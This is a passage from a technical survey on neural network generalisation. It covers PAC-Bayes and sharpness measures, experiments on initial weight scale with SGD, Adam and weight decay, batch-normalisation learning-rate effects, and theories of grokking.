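Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues argue that flatness can't guarantee generalisation by itself and must be combined with the size of the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with random noise in their weights, show how. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every trained weight, the training loss rises by about (s²/2) × the Hessian trace. The bound also has a complexity term that grows with

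‖w‖²/(2s²),

where w is the vector of trained weights. A flat solution tolerates more noise, which allows a larger s and makes this term smaller. We can also replace ‖w‖ with the distance from the initial weights, because the starting point does not depend on the training data.

This combination improves on distance alone in a very wide network. As σ grows, the distance ω travels levels off, but the sensitivity of the outputs to changes in ω increases in proportion to σ^L. The noise the network can tolerate therefore shrinks as 1/σ^L, and the complexity term rises as σ^(2L).

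### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

A measure may predict generalisation well in one experiment by chance, so researchers have compared many measures on large collections of networks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known comparison, by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, which covered more than 40 measures and over 10,000 trained networks. Its main score is 1 if a measure ranks networks in exactly the same order as their generalisation gaps, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Two measures that combined sharpness (the opposite of flatness) with weight norms scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ordered roughly 68% and 70% of pairs of networks correctly. Removing the norm from these measures made little difference to their scores.

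Dziugaite and colleagues re-examined this approach in 2020 and argued that average scores can hide the settings where a measure fails. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) conclude from both studies that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training.

Zhang and Louis then tested whether measures stay stable when test error does. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and calculated the path norm by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant does not change this norm. With small training sets, SGD with momentum gave a path norm of about 10⁵, and Adam at the same learning rate gave about 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 10⁵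 and 10⁶ but barely changed test error.

The path norm also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%. It fell slowly under SGD and rose about a hundredfold under Adam at the higher learning rate. Comparing path norms at two values of σ could therefore give different results depending on the optimiser and when training stops.

Zhang and Louis found a more stable measure in a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set, which guess and check samples directly. The bound tracked changes in dataset difficulty and training-set size, but it does not depend on which solution training finds. In a ReLU classifier without biases, σ does not affect the probability either, so the bound cannot explain why different initial scales lead to different test errors.

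Cheng and colleagues returned to sharpness and complexity, this time keeping them as separate measures. They trained at least 48 networks in each setting and kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less. They counted a contradiction whenever one of these networks had lower sharpness and lower complexity than another but a larger gap between test and training loss.

The rate of contradictions depended heavily on how sharpness was measured. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the Hessian trace and the weight norm gave contradictions in 49.5% of the relevant pairs. Measuring sharpness instead by the rise in loss under larger changes to the weights reduced this to 3.4%. But pooling networks with different architectures raised the rate to about 30%, even with the better measure.

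Replacing the weight norm with the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images kept the rate at about 2% in the same pooled comparison. Part of this success may come from how Cheng and colleagues define the gap, which is almost equal to the test loss because the training loss is close to zero. Doubling all the outputs roughly doubles the loss on an image that the network confidently misclassifies, without adding any mistakes. Output size could therefore predict test loss better than it predicts test accuracy.

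Even the best pair of measures had contradictions in 27.7% of cases for a wide residual network without batch normalisation. Cheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, but not σ, so their results don't show whether the successful pairs would also rank networks with different initial scales.

### Estimating the hidden penalty from gradients

Instead of choosing a norm in advance, researchers can try to estimate what training implicitly penalises. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, assume that the trained weights minimise the training loss plus an unknown penalty R. At such a minimum, the two gradients cancel:

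∇R = −∇(training loss).

The right-hand side is known, so researchers choose a family of penalties, such as λ‖w‖², and find the λ that matches it best. Another version of the method compares each weight update during training with the update that the loss gradient alone would produce.

The method recovered the L1 and L2 penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to ReLU networks, except when the penalties were very strong or very weak. It also recovered the known effects of early stopping in linear regression and of the step size in gradient descent. It worked less well for dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. An L2 penalty explained little of the gradient, and retraining with that penalty in place of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance.

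Initial scale is a harder case, and these experiments did not vary it. At an interpolating solution, the gradient of the training loss is almost zero, so the first version would estimate almost no penalty for any σ. The second version detects updates that depart from the loss gradient, but changing σ causes no such departure. In a diagonal linear network, gradient descent follows the loss gradient throughout, yet the norm of its solution still depends on the starting scale. The method also requires a version of training without the feature under study, which is impossible here because every network needs initial weights.

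### Correlation and cause

The retraining test that Rudoler and colleagues applied to dropout is stricter than a correlation because it changes the supposed cause and checks the result. Cheng and colleagues similarly distinguish quantities that improve networks when penalised during training from quantities that correctly rank trained networks. For example, weight decay often improves test performance, even though rescaling can change the weight norm without changing the function the network computes.

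Antisymmetric initialisation is a test of this kind for σ, because it removes the part of a wide network's initial function that would remain after training but keeps the large weights. Under squared loss, it also gives the same Hessian trace and the same outputs on the training examples as ordinary initialisation at the same σ.

In the two-weight model at σ = 3, antisymmetric initialisation, which uses two copies of the model, reduces the squared test error from 5.76 to zero but raises the final total weight norm from 3.16 to 4.85. The Hessian trace is 1 in both cases. Weight norm ranked the ordinary models correctly only because larger starting weights came with a larger leftover. A norm calculated from the combined function would rank these two models correctly, since the effective weights are (1, 0) with antisymmetric initialisation and (1, 3) without it.

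This argument applies to lazy training. When networks learn features, a norm can be part of the cause, as in diagonal linear networks. Even then, the norm alone does not predict test error. In the worked example for those networks, the solution with the smaller L1 norm was better for one set of true weights and worse for the other. Both sets of true weights fit the training example exactly. Any measure calculated only from the trained network and its training data therefore ranks the solutions the same way in both cases, and must be wrong in one.

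## Experiments on optimiser, learning rate, batch size and weight decay

Antisymmetric initialisation tests one possible cause of the effect of σ by changing the starting function. Researchers can also keep the starting weights and change the training procedure. If a large σ worsens test performance under one procedure but not another, the difference between the procedures is a clue to the cause. Das and colleagues made this comparison with 6,250 networks.

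### The main experiment

Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer residual network with batch normalisation and about 6.6 million parameters, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and kept another 10,000 for validation. Each convolutional or dense weight started from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n, where n is the unit's number of inputs. σ therefore scales these weights in every layer, and He initialisation corresponds to σ ≈ 1.41. They tried 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5, five batch sizes from 16 to 256 and five optimisers, with ten random seeds for each combination.

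The experiments used plain SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon. Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to each update. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, and AdamW is Adam with weight decay. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and rescales it so that the weights move by similar amounts in its strong and weak directions. Every run started at a learning rate of 0.001 and lowered it gradually over 300 epochs.

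At batch size 128, SGD's test accuracy fell from 85.0% to 58.6% while training accuracy stayed near perfect. The spread was 26.5 points for SGD, but 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay can't explain its small spread. Batch size made little difference to SGD's spread, which was 22.8 points at batch size 16 and 25.7 at 256, while Adam's rose from 1.6 to 5.3.

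These test accuracies come from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, when a network may not yet fit its training data. With Adam at batch size 16, validation loss was lowest after about six epochs, when training accuracy averaged roughly 95%. The 1.6-point spread is therefore not a comparison at equal training error. Validation accuracy after all 300 epochs is a fairer measure, because by then all these networks had reached 99.5% training accuracy.

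| Optimiser | Batch size | Final validation accuracy, σ = 0.1 (%) | Final validation accuracy, σ = 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 16 | 89.0 | 69.9 |
| SGD with momentum | 16 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Adam | 16 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| SGD | 128 | 85.6 | 61.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 128 | 88.6 | 67.1 |
| Adam | 128 | 88.5 | 86.3 |

The contrast between SGD and Adam survives this check, so it does not depend on how Das and colleagues chose the epoch.

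### More epochs, higher learning rates and an L2 penalty

Insufficient training does not explain SGD's low accuracy at large σ. Das and colleagues trained with SGD for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with one seed. The spread was 21.9 points at batch size 16, almost the same as after 300 epochs, and stayed at about 26 points at batch size 128.

Higher learning rates and an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, worked much better. The table shows SGD's spread across five values of σ, in percentage points, at batch size 128.

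| L2 penalty λ | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 21.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy was between 88.4% and 88.7% at every σ, a spread of 0.3 points. Without the penalty, the best accuracy at that learning rate was 88.1%, so the penalty raised the poor results to the level of the good ones. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same penalty still left a spread of 18.5 points. Many of these figures come from a single seed. At a learning rate of 0.1 without a penalty, training accuracy averaged 98.8%, slightly short of a full fit.

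Das and colleagues also tried a standard, well-tuned training setup with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, an L2 penalty of 0.0005, and random flips and crops of the training images. At batch size 128, it gave 94.2% test accuracy at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5, the only two values they tested. Adam with the same flips and crops was also insensitive to σ, but reached only about 89%. A training procedure can therefore remove the effect of initial scale without giving the best test accuracy.

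At a learning rate of 0.001 and batch size 128, the flips and crops alone reduced SGD's spread but still left it at 18.9 points, and the network with σ = 2.5 then fitted only about 76% of its training images.

### Deeper networks

In much deeper networks, a large σ mostly prevented SGD from fitting the data. At batch size 128, SGD's spread was 24.2 points for a 56-layer residual network and 20.4 for a 110-layer one, slightly less than for ResNet-9. But the 56-layer network with σ = 2.5 reached only 60.7% training accuracy and 47.1% test accuracy, so the networks being compared did not have equal training error.

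Besides being deeper, the 56-layer network had about an eighth as many parameters as ResNet-9, and it averaged the values in its last feature maps, whereas ResNet-9 took their maximum. Das and colleagues also stopped training the deep networks early if they went 30 epochs without improving. When they gave ResNet-9 the same averaging step, it too failed to fit the data at σ = 2.5, reaching 85.5% training accuracy, so the averaging accounts for part of the failure.

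### How much of this is a learning-rate effect?

Larger initial weights slow the training of a batch-normalised layer, as they did in the networks of Liao and colleagues. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, showed that multiplying the initial weights of a normalised layer by C is equivalent to dividing its learning rate by C². Training depends on the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the norm of the layer's weights. Arora and colleagues therefore urged researchers to report the initialisation along with the learning rate.

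The initial weights are 25 times larger at σ = 2.5 than at σ = 0.1, so the effective learning rate of the normalised layers starts 625 times smaller. At a nominal learning rate of 0.001, these layers start training in the σ = 2.5 network as they would in the σ = 0.1 network at a learning rate of 0.0000016.

The factor of 625 does not apply to the whole network. According to *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020), rescaling the network's weights leaves the loss unchanged only if normalisation follows every linear layer and the last layer stays fixed. A classifier's last layer usually isn't followed by normalisation, so its initial outputs still grow with σ.

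If σ acts mainly through the effective learning rate, then test accuracy should depend on η and σ only through the ratio η/σ². As a check, the table sorts Das and colleagues' results at batch size 16, without an L2 penalty, by this ratio.

| η/σ² | Learning rate η | σ | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 65.4 |
| 0.00031 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 69.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 74.3 |
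| 0.0016 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| 0.0031 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 80.9 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 80.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 87.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 88.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.6 |

Accuracy rises steadily with the ratio η/σ² and levels off at high values, and the results for both learning rates fall on the same curve. At batch size 128 the trend is slightly less regular, but the only two settings with equal ratios gave similar accuracy, 85.0% with η = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, and 84.8% with η = 0.1 and σ = 1. Most of the effect of σ on SGD in this network therefore seems to come from a learning rate that is too low.

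Batch size fits the same pattern. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16, accuracy at the five values of σ was 88.1%, 80.9%, 74.3%, 69.1% and 65.4%. With a learning rate ten times higher and batches eight times larger, it was 88.1%, 82.8%, 75.6%, 67.8% and 64.3%. Accuracy seems to depend on roughly η/(bσ²), where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size.

At a fixed number of epochs, a higher η/b means more total movement, because the number of steps is proportional to 1/b, and it also means noisier steps. Either could explain the ratio's effect on accuracy. The 5,000-epoch run greatly increased the total movement available but left accuracy almost unchanged at every σ, which suggests that the effect comes from the size and noise of the individual steps.

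A thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. Suppose normalisation made the loss independent of the size of all the weights, and training used infinitely small steps over the full training set. Multiplying the initial weights by c would then slow training by a factor of c² but would not change the path, so every σ would lead to the same classifier. Any effect of σ in such a network can only come from finite steps or minibatch noise. In ResNet-9, it can also come from parameters whose size affects the loss, such as those of the last layer.

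This explanation depends on normalisation. Mehta and colleagues used two-layer networks without normalisation, and their sine networks still memorised the data after they raised the first layer's learning rate.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues explain their results differently. They propose that the effect of the initial scale fades on a timescale set by the optimiser, and that the number of epochs is a poor measure of it. They define three running totals, or clocks, over the training steps k:

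- (1/b) Σ η_k² for the noise in SGD
- λ Σ η_k for an L2 penalty
- Σ η_k for adaptive optimisers such as Adam

A network with one hidden unit, f(x) = abx, shows where they come from. Let D = a² − b², the imbalance between its two weights (b is a weight here, not the batch size), and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab when x = 1. One gradient step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. Squaring and subtracting gives

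D_new = (1 − η²g²)D.

Under SGD, the terms proportional to η cancel, so each step changes D only in proportion to η²g². Minibatch noise contributes to the average of g² in inverse proportion to the batch size, so its effect on D is proportional to η² divided by the batch size. An L2 penalty also multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, which shrinks D at a rate proportional to ηλ. Adam rescales the two gradients by different factors, p and q, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel, and D changes by about −2ηgab(p − q) per step.

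Das and colleagues simulated this model starting from a = 1 and b = 6, where D = −35, with a target product of 1. After 20 steps of full-batch gradient descent, D was still about −35 at a learning rate of 0.01 but about −3 at 0.04. SGD with targets that alternated between 0, 1 and 2 brought D close to zero. Full-batch Adam moved D only to about −27 and then stalled because the gradient had vanished. Adam with the same alternating targets also brought D to zero.

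Every weight setting with ab = 1 computes the same function, so the model shows how the final weights depend on the starting weights, but not how the starting weights affect test error. Das and colleagues use the clocks to organise their results and do not claim to have proved them for residual networks.

We can estimate the SGD clock by ignoring the gradual fall in the learning rate. With 40,000 images and batches of 128, 300 epochs take 93,750 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the clock reaches 93,750 × 0.001² / 128 ≈ 0.0007. With batches of 16, the same number of epochs takes 750,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the clock then reaches 750,000 × 0.01² / 16 ≈ 4.7, about 6,400 times as much.

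| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The spread is large whenever the clock is below 1 and much smaller when it is above 4. But all the runs above 4 reached that value through a higher learning rate, so the table does not show that training long enough at a low learning rate would also reduce the spread. At a fixed number of epochs the clock depends only on η/b, so an explanation based on the clock is hard to distinguish from one based on the learning rate.

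### Why weight decay removes the initial scale

The L2 clock has a more direct meaning. If the penalty were the only force on a weight, each step would multiply it by 1 − ηλ, and after training it would be e^(−T) times its starting size, where T is the clock. At batch size 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 0.001 gives T ≈ 0.94, which leaves 39% of the starting size. Raising λ to 0.005 gives T ≈ 4.7, which leaves about 1%. The spread was 17.4 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. (The falling learning rate roughly halves both values of T, so the true reductions are smaller.)

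In the linear model with two weights, the second weight stays at σ without decay because the training data never affect it. The same decay would shrink that weight towards zero and so reduce the test error.

In a normalised layer, decay also resets the effective learning rate. Arora and colleagues proved that the gradient is always at right angles to the weights in such a layer, so by Pythagoras every plain gradient step makes the weights longer. Let s be the squared norm of the weights and G the size of the gradient once we rescale the weights to length 1. A step adds η²G²/s to s, and an L2 penalty removes about 2ηλs. The two balance when

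s² = ηG²/(2λ),

and the effective learning rate η/s is then √(2ηλ)/G. The starting size of the weights does not appear in either expression. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same equilibrium and notes that weights are usually away from it at initialisation and after each drop in the learning rate.

Without decay, s can only grow, and treating G as roughly constant between steps gives

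s² ≈ s₀² + 2η² Σ G²,

where s₀ is the starting value. The initial scale stops mattering once the sum outweighs s₀², which is 25⁴, or about 390,000, times larger at σ = 2.5 than at σ = 0.1. The gradients also shrink once the network fits its data, so the sum almost stops growing. Both facts help explain why 5,000 epochs changed so little. They also agree with the final weight norms that Das and colleagues measured, which still increased with σ after SGD but fell in a common range after Adam, AdamW or Muon.

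Weight decay can also improve a network long after the network has fit its training data, so the measured benefit can depend on when training stops.

### What minibatch noise does in simpler models

In diagonal linear networks, SGD noise acts like a smaller initial scale. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, modelled SGD as a continuous random process and proved that, with high probability, it reaches the solution that gradient descent would reach from

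α_∞ = α · exp(−2ηh ∫L dt).

Here α is the actual initial scale, h is the mean square of the relevant input coordinate and ∫L dt is the training loss summed over training. If h = 1 and η∫L dt = 0.5, SGD behaves as if the weights had started at 37% of their actual size. When the loss falls more slowly, the integral is larger and the effective scale is smaller, which favours sparser solutions.

Pesme and colleagues tested the formula on 40 examples with 100 input coordinates, five of which mattered. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, calculated α_∞ from its losses and then ran gradient descent from α_∞. Both runs ended at nearly the same solution, which generalised better than the solution gradient descent reached from α = 0.01.

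In this model, the starting scale still matters despite the noise. For small α, Pesme and colleagues derive a bound under which the ratio of effective to starting scale, α_∞/α, shrinks at least as fast as a power of α, so SGD reduces small scales proportionally more than larger ones. If that power were ½, for instance, SGD from α = 0.1 and α = 0.01 would behave like gradient descent from about 0.03 and 0.001, and a tenfold difference in scale would become about thirtyfold. For very large α, they expect SGD and gradient descent to reach the same solution, as they observed in experiments.

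Noise can erase part of the starting weights in other cases. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, studied first-layer weights attached to input features that have no bearing on the target. For deep linear networks with squared loss, they proved that one step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies such a weight by

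1 − ηam,

where m is the feature's mean square and a measures how strongly the later layers use the unit. Minibatch SGD subtracts a further (η²/2b)a²c² from this factor on average, where b is again the batch size and c depends on how much the feature varies.

Under full-batch gradient descent, the later layers often stop using a unit before its irrelevant weights have shrunk to zero. Then a = 0, so the shrinking stops and part of the random initialisation stays in the first layer. Minibatch SGD can continue to shrink these weights after the loss has levelled off, as long as the weights keep oscillating, which they do when labels are noisy or the network cannot fit the target exactly. In a two-layer diagonal network, this shrinking takes a number of steps proportional to b/η², which matches the SGD timescale of Das and colleagues.

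The condition matters for networks that interpolate their data, because under squared loss every example's gradient is zero at an exact fit, and so is the minibatch noise. Beneventano and colleagues also point out that some inputs, such as the corner pixels of MNIST, are zero in every image. The weights on these inputs receive no gradient at any batch size, so only explicit weight decay removes them.

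### Why Adam is less sensitive to σ

Adam's small spread is largely due to the size of its steps. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a typical weight moves by about the learning rate η per step whether its gradient is large or small. In a unit with 2,304 inputs, such as a 3×3 filter over 256 channels, the initial weights have a typical size of 0.002 at σ = 0.1 and 0.052 at σ = 2.5. With η = 0.001, Adam can move a weight by 0.052 in 52 steps in the same direction. Even if the direction of each step were random, 93,750 steps would move the weight about 0.3 from its start, which is much more than its typical initial size at either scale.

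SGD has no such correction, so in a normalised layer its relative step size falls by a factor of 625 between the two scales, compared with about 25 for Adam.

The theory of very wide networks seems to conflict with this. Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved that plain SGD and full-batch gradient descent reach essentially the same function in a sufficiently wide network with a small learning rate, while adaptive methods generally reach a different one. In an example with AdaGrad, which divides each weight's gradient by the root of the sum of its squared past gradients, the trained network is still a minimum-norm interpolator plus a term of order σ^L, but the norm is different. Adaptive training therefore does not remove the part of the output that comes from the random initial weights.

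The linear model with training input (1, 2) and target 1 shows both effects. Let the weights start at (2σ, −σ), so the initial output on the training input is zero. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2) and ends at (0.2 + 2σ, 0.4 − σ). AdaGrad cancels the difference in gradient size between the two weights, so it moves both equally and ends at (0.33 + 2σ, 0.33 − σ). On the new input (1, 0), the outputs are 0.2 + 2σ and 0.33 + 2σ. AdaGrad reaches a different interpolating solution, but the error due to σ is the same. Adam would also move both weights equally here, since the gradient always points along the same line.

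The two results are compatible because the theorem covers only lazy training, whereas in Das and colleagues' experiments Adam moved the weights so far that their final norms hardly depended on σ. Batch normalisation also weakens the term that the theorem describes. In a normalised network, only the last layer's scale affects the size of the initial outputs, so they grow roughly in proportion to σ instead of σ^L.

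Adam's insensitivity to σ therefore depends on more than its update rule. In a very wide network without normalisation, Adam should leave a test error that grows with σ if the learning rate is low enough to keep training lazy. Experiments by Nonnenmacher and colleagues are consistent with this. In their MNIST networks, which had no normalisation, test performance at equal training loss depended considerably on both σ and whether they used gradient descent, SGD or AdaGrad. Their wider networks also performed worse on test images when trained with AdaGrad or Adam than when trained with plain gradient descent to the same training loss.

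## Networks followed long after they fit the training data

Weight decay can shrink the starting weights until their scale no longer matters, but a network may fit its training data long before this happens. Some networks then do badly on test data for a long time before improving sharply, a change called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

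In grokking, a single training run passes through two very different solutions from the same initial weights. Both have 100% training accuracy, though their training loss may differ. Test accuracy can be near chance at the first and near perfect at the second. Enlarging the initial weights is one way to produce the delay between them, so these runs show how training can erase the effect of a large initial scale.

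### Producing the delay on ordinary tasks

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on MNIST with two changes to ordinary training. They used 1,000 training images instead of 60,000, and they multiplied all the standard initial weights by a factor α greater than 1. They trained a three-layer ReLU network with AdamW on squared loss. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy rose much later.

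They found weaker delays on other kinds of data.

| Task | Training examples | α | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews as positive or negative | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | Fitted the data within about 100 steps; began to generalise after about 1,000 |
| Predicting a property of molecules | 200 | 3 | None | Test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps |

With standard initial weights, neither task showed a delay. The molecule experiment better isolates the effect of initial weight scale, because both networks trained without weight decay. In the film-review experiment, only the network with enlarged initial weights used weight decay.

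Liu and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a randomly initialised "teacher" from 100 examples. At α = 0.5, the networks generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. At α = 2, they failed to generalise within 100,000 steps without decay, generalised slowly with a decay of 0.03, and generalised faster with a decay of 1. Because this was a regression task, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of predictions within 0.01 of the target. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, warn that such accuracy curves can mislead because they depend on the threshold chosen.

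### Does the network wait for its weights to shrink?

Liu and colleagues attributed the delay to the norm of the weights. They trained networks at different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Test loss was lowest in a middle range and rose on both sides of it. A network that starts above this range can fit the training data at once but generalises only after something reduces its norm.

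If weight decay λ is the only force on the weights, their norm falls from w₀ to a better value w_c in a time of

ln(w₀/w_c)/λ.

For the MNIST network with α = 9, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 0.1, AdamW shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step. At that rate, they would take ln(9)/0.0001 ≈ 22,000 steps to return to their standard size. This estimate is inversely proportional to λ, and so was the time to generalise in the experiments when λ was between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than inverse proportionality would predict.

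Liu and colleagues also tested the explanation by holding the weight norm fixed. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, a task that normally produces grokking at standard initial weights. In an ordinary run, the norm rose while the network overfitted, then fell below its starting value as test accuracy improved. When they held the norm at 0.8 times its standard initial value, training and test accuracy rose at almost the same time.

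That is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show why a smaller norm helps. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that the norm of a homogeneous network does not limit which classifiers it can represent, so a smaller norm must help through its effect on training.

Kumar and colleagues found cases that the norm account can't explain. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent on squared loss and no weight decay. The network still generalised late, and its weight norm increased during training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

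### Late feature learning

Kumar and colleagues proposed that grokking happens when a network first fits its data by lazy training and learns useful features only later. In their main example, the target depends on the square of the input's component along a single direction. With D input values, the untrained network's kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while a network that learns the relevant direction needs on the order of D. For D = 100, that is 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants.

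Between these limits, generalisation requires feature learning. The network begins by fitting the data largely with a linear function. Its initial kernel favours this function, but the function is wrong for this target, so the test loss rises. In one run, the hidden units began to align with the relevant direction after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and the test loss fell. This run also had no weight decay, and the weight norm again increased.

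To test the account, Kumar and colleagues subtracted the untrained network's output from the network's output during training and scaled the difference by a multiplier that they varied, as in other experiments on lazy training. Larger multipliers lengthened the delay, and small ones removed it. On the MNIST task from *Omnigrok*, lowering the multiplier to 0.0001 removed the delay without changing the initial weight norm. In a two-layer network, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as quadrupling the multiplier. These results suggest that a large initial norm delays generalization by making training lazy.

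They also removed the delay in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, but that result is harder to interpret. They recommend dividing the learning rate by the square of the multiplier to keep the early speed of training constant, so smaller multipliers get higher learning rates. With AdamW, a higher learning rate also makes weight decay act faster, so part of the improvement at small multipliers could come from decay. The runs with plain gradient descent and no decay don't have this problem.

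A lazy start leads to grokking only when the initial features suit the task badly and there is enough data to learn better ones. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the multiplier fixed and changed how well the labels suited the initial kernel. When the labels followed the pattern the kernel learns most easily, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th easiest pattern, test loss fell late. With the 100th, the network never generalised from the available data.

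### How weight decay sets the length of the wait

Lyu and colleagues combined the two explanations in a proof for smooth homogeneous networks with a large initial scale α, a small weight decay λ and an output of zero at initialization. Early in training, decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction, so after time t they are close to αe^(−λt) times a fixed starting vector. In a network with L layers, a small change in direction then changes the output in proportion to (αe^(−λt))^L. While this factor is large, tiny changes in direction are enough to fit the labels, and training stays lazy.

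Once αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, the direction of the weights must change substantially to keep the fit. This happens at

t ≈ log(α)/λ.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, as α grows, the network behaves like the kernel solution until just before this time. Just after it, the network meets the necessary conditions for being the smallest-norm fit or, in classification, the widest-margin classifier, though these conditions do not guarantee that it is. In this account, the shrinking norm sets when the network changes from lazy training to feature learning, and that change determines what happens to test error.

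Nishiyama and Imaizumi derived the corresponding law for diagonal linear networks:

t ≈ 2 log(α)/λ.

The factor of 2 comes from the choice of time units, in which weight decay shrinks each weight as e^(−λt/2). The squared initial scale, which determines the norm that training minimises, therefore shrinks as α²e^(−λt), and the lazy phase ends when this quantity is about 1.

For α = 10 and λ = 0.01, the wait is 2 × 2.303/0.01 ≈ 460 time units. Squaring α to 100 doubles the wait to about 920 units, and so does halving λ. The network fits its data in a time of order 1/α², or about 0.01 units when α = 10, so the wait takes up nearly all the training time. The change then takes a time that does not grow with α, which makes it look sudden.

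Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that with any positive weight decay λ, the network eventually reaches the solution of linear regression with an L1 penalty, whatever its initial scale, though a larger α makes this take longer. Without weight decay, the effect of α is permanent, which is at least consistent with the ResNet-9 runs that showed no late improvement after 5,000 epochs.

Lyu and colleagues tested their theory by training a matrix factorisation to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. With an initialisation scale of α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, their formula predicts a change after about 230,000 steps. Training loss reached its minimum after about 10 steps, but test loss dropped only after about a million. That is about four times later than predicted, though the theorem describes the limit of very large α.

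A two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the sums modulo 97 showed the same dependence on initial scale. With He initialisation and small weight decay, training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, when test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps. Raising the initial scale by factors of up to 100 delayed the jump further. The second layer started at zero in these runs, so large initial outputs could not have caused the extra delay.

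### When the late change does harm

The late solution generalises better only if it suits the target. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal linear network on 256 examples with 100,000 input coordinates, three of which determined the label. The early, L2-like solution needs on the order of 300,000 examples to generalise here, while the late, L1-like one needs on the order of 100. The network quickly fitted its training data but did badly on test data, and later reached 100% test accuracy.

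They then built a dataset of 32 examples that a dense weight vector could separate with a wide L2 margin. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data early on, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%. They call this "misgrokking". The large initial scale had helped here, and weight decay removed the benefit.

Without weight decay, a similar change can take far longer. Lyu and colleagues repeated the modular-addition experiment with λ = 0 and raised the learning rate as the loss fell. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, also describe the change as later and less sharp without decay. In examples from Kumar and colleagues that used squared loss, the change still happened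 within a practical number of steps without decay.

### A delay with fixed features

Grokking does not require feature learning either. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Its features are fixed, so training cannot move from a lazy to a feature-learning regime.

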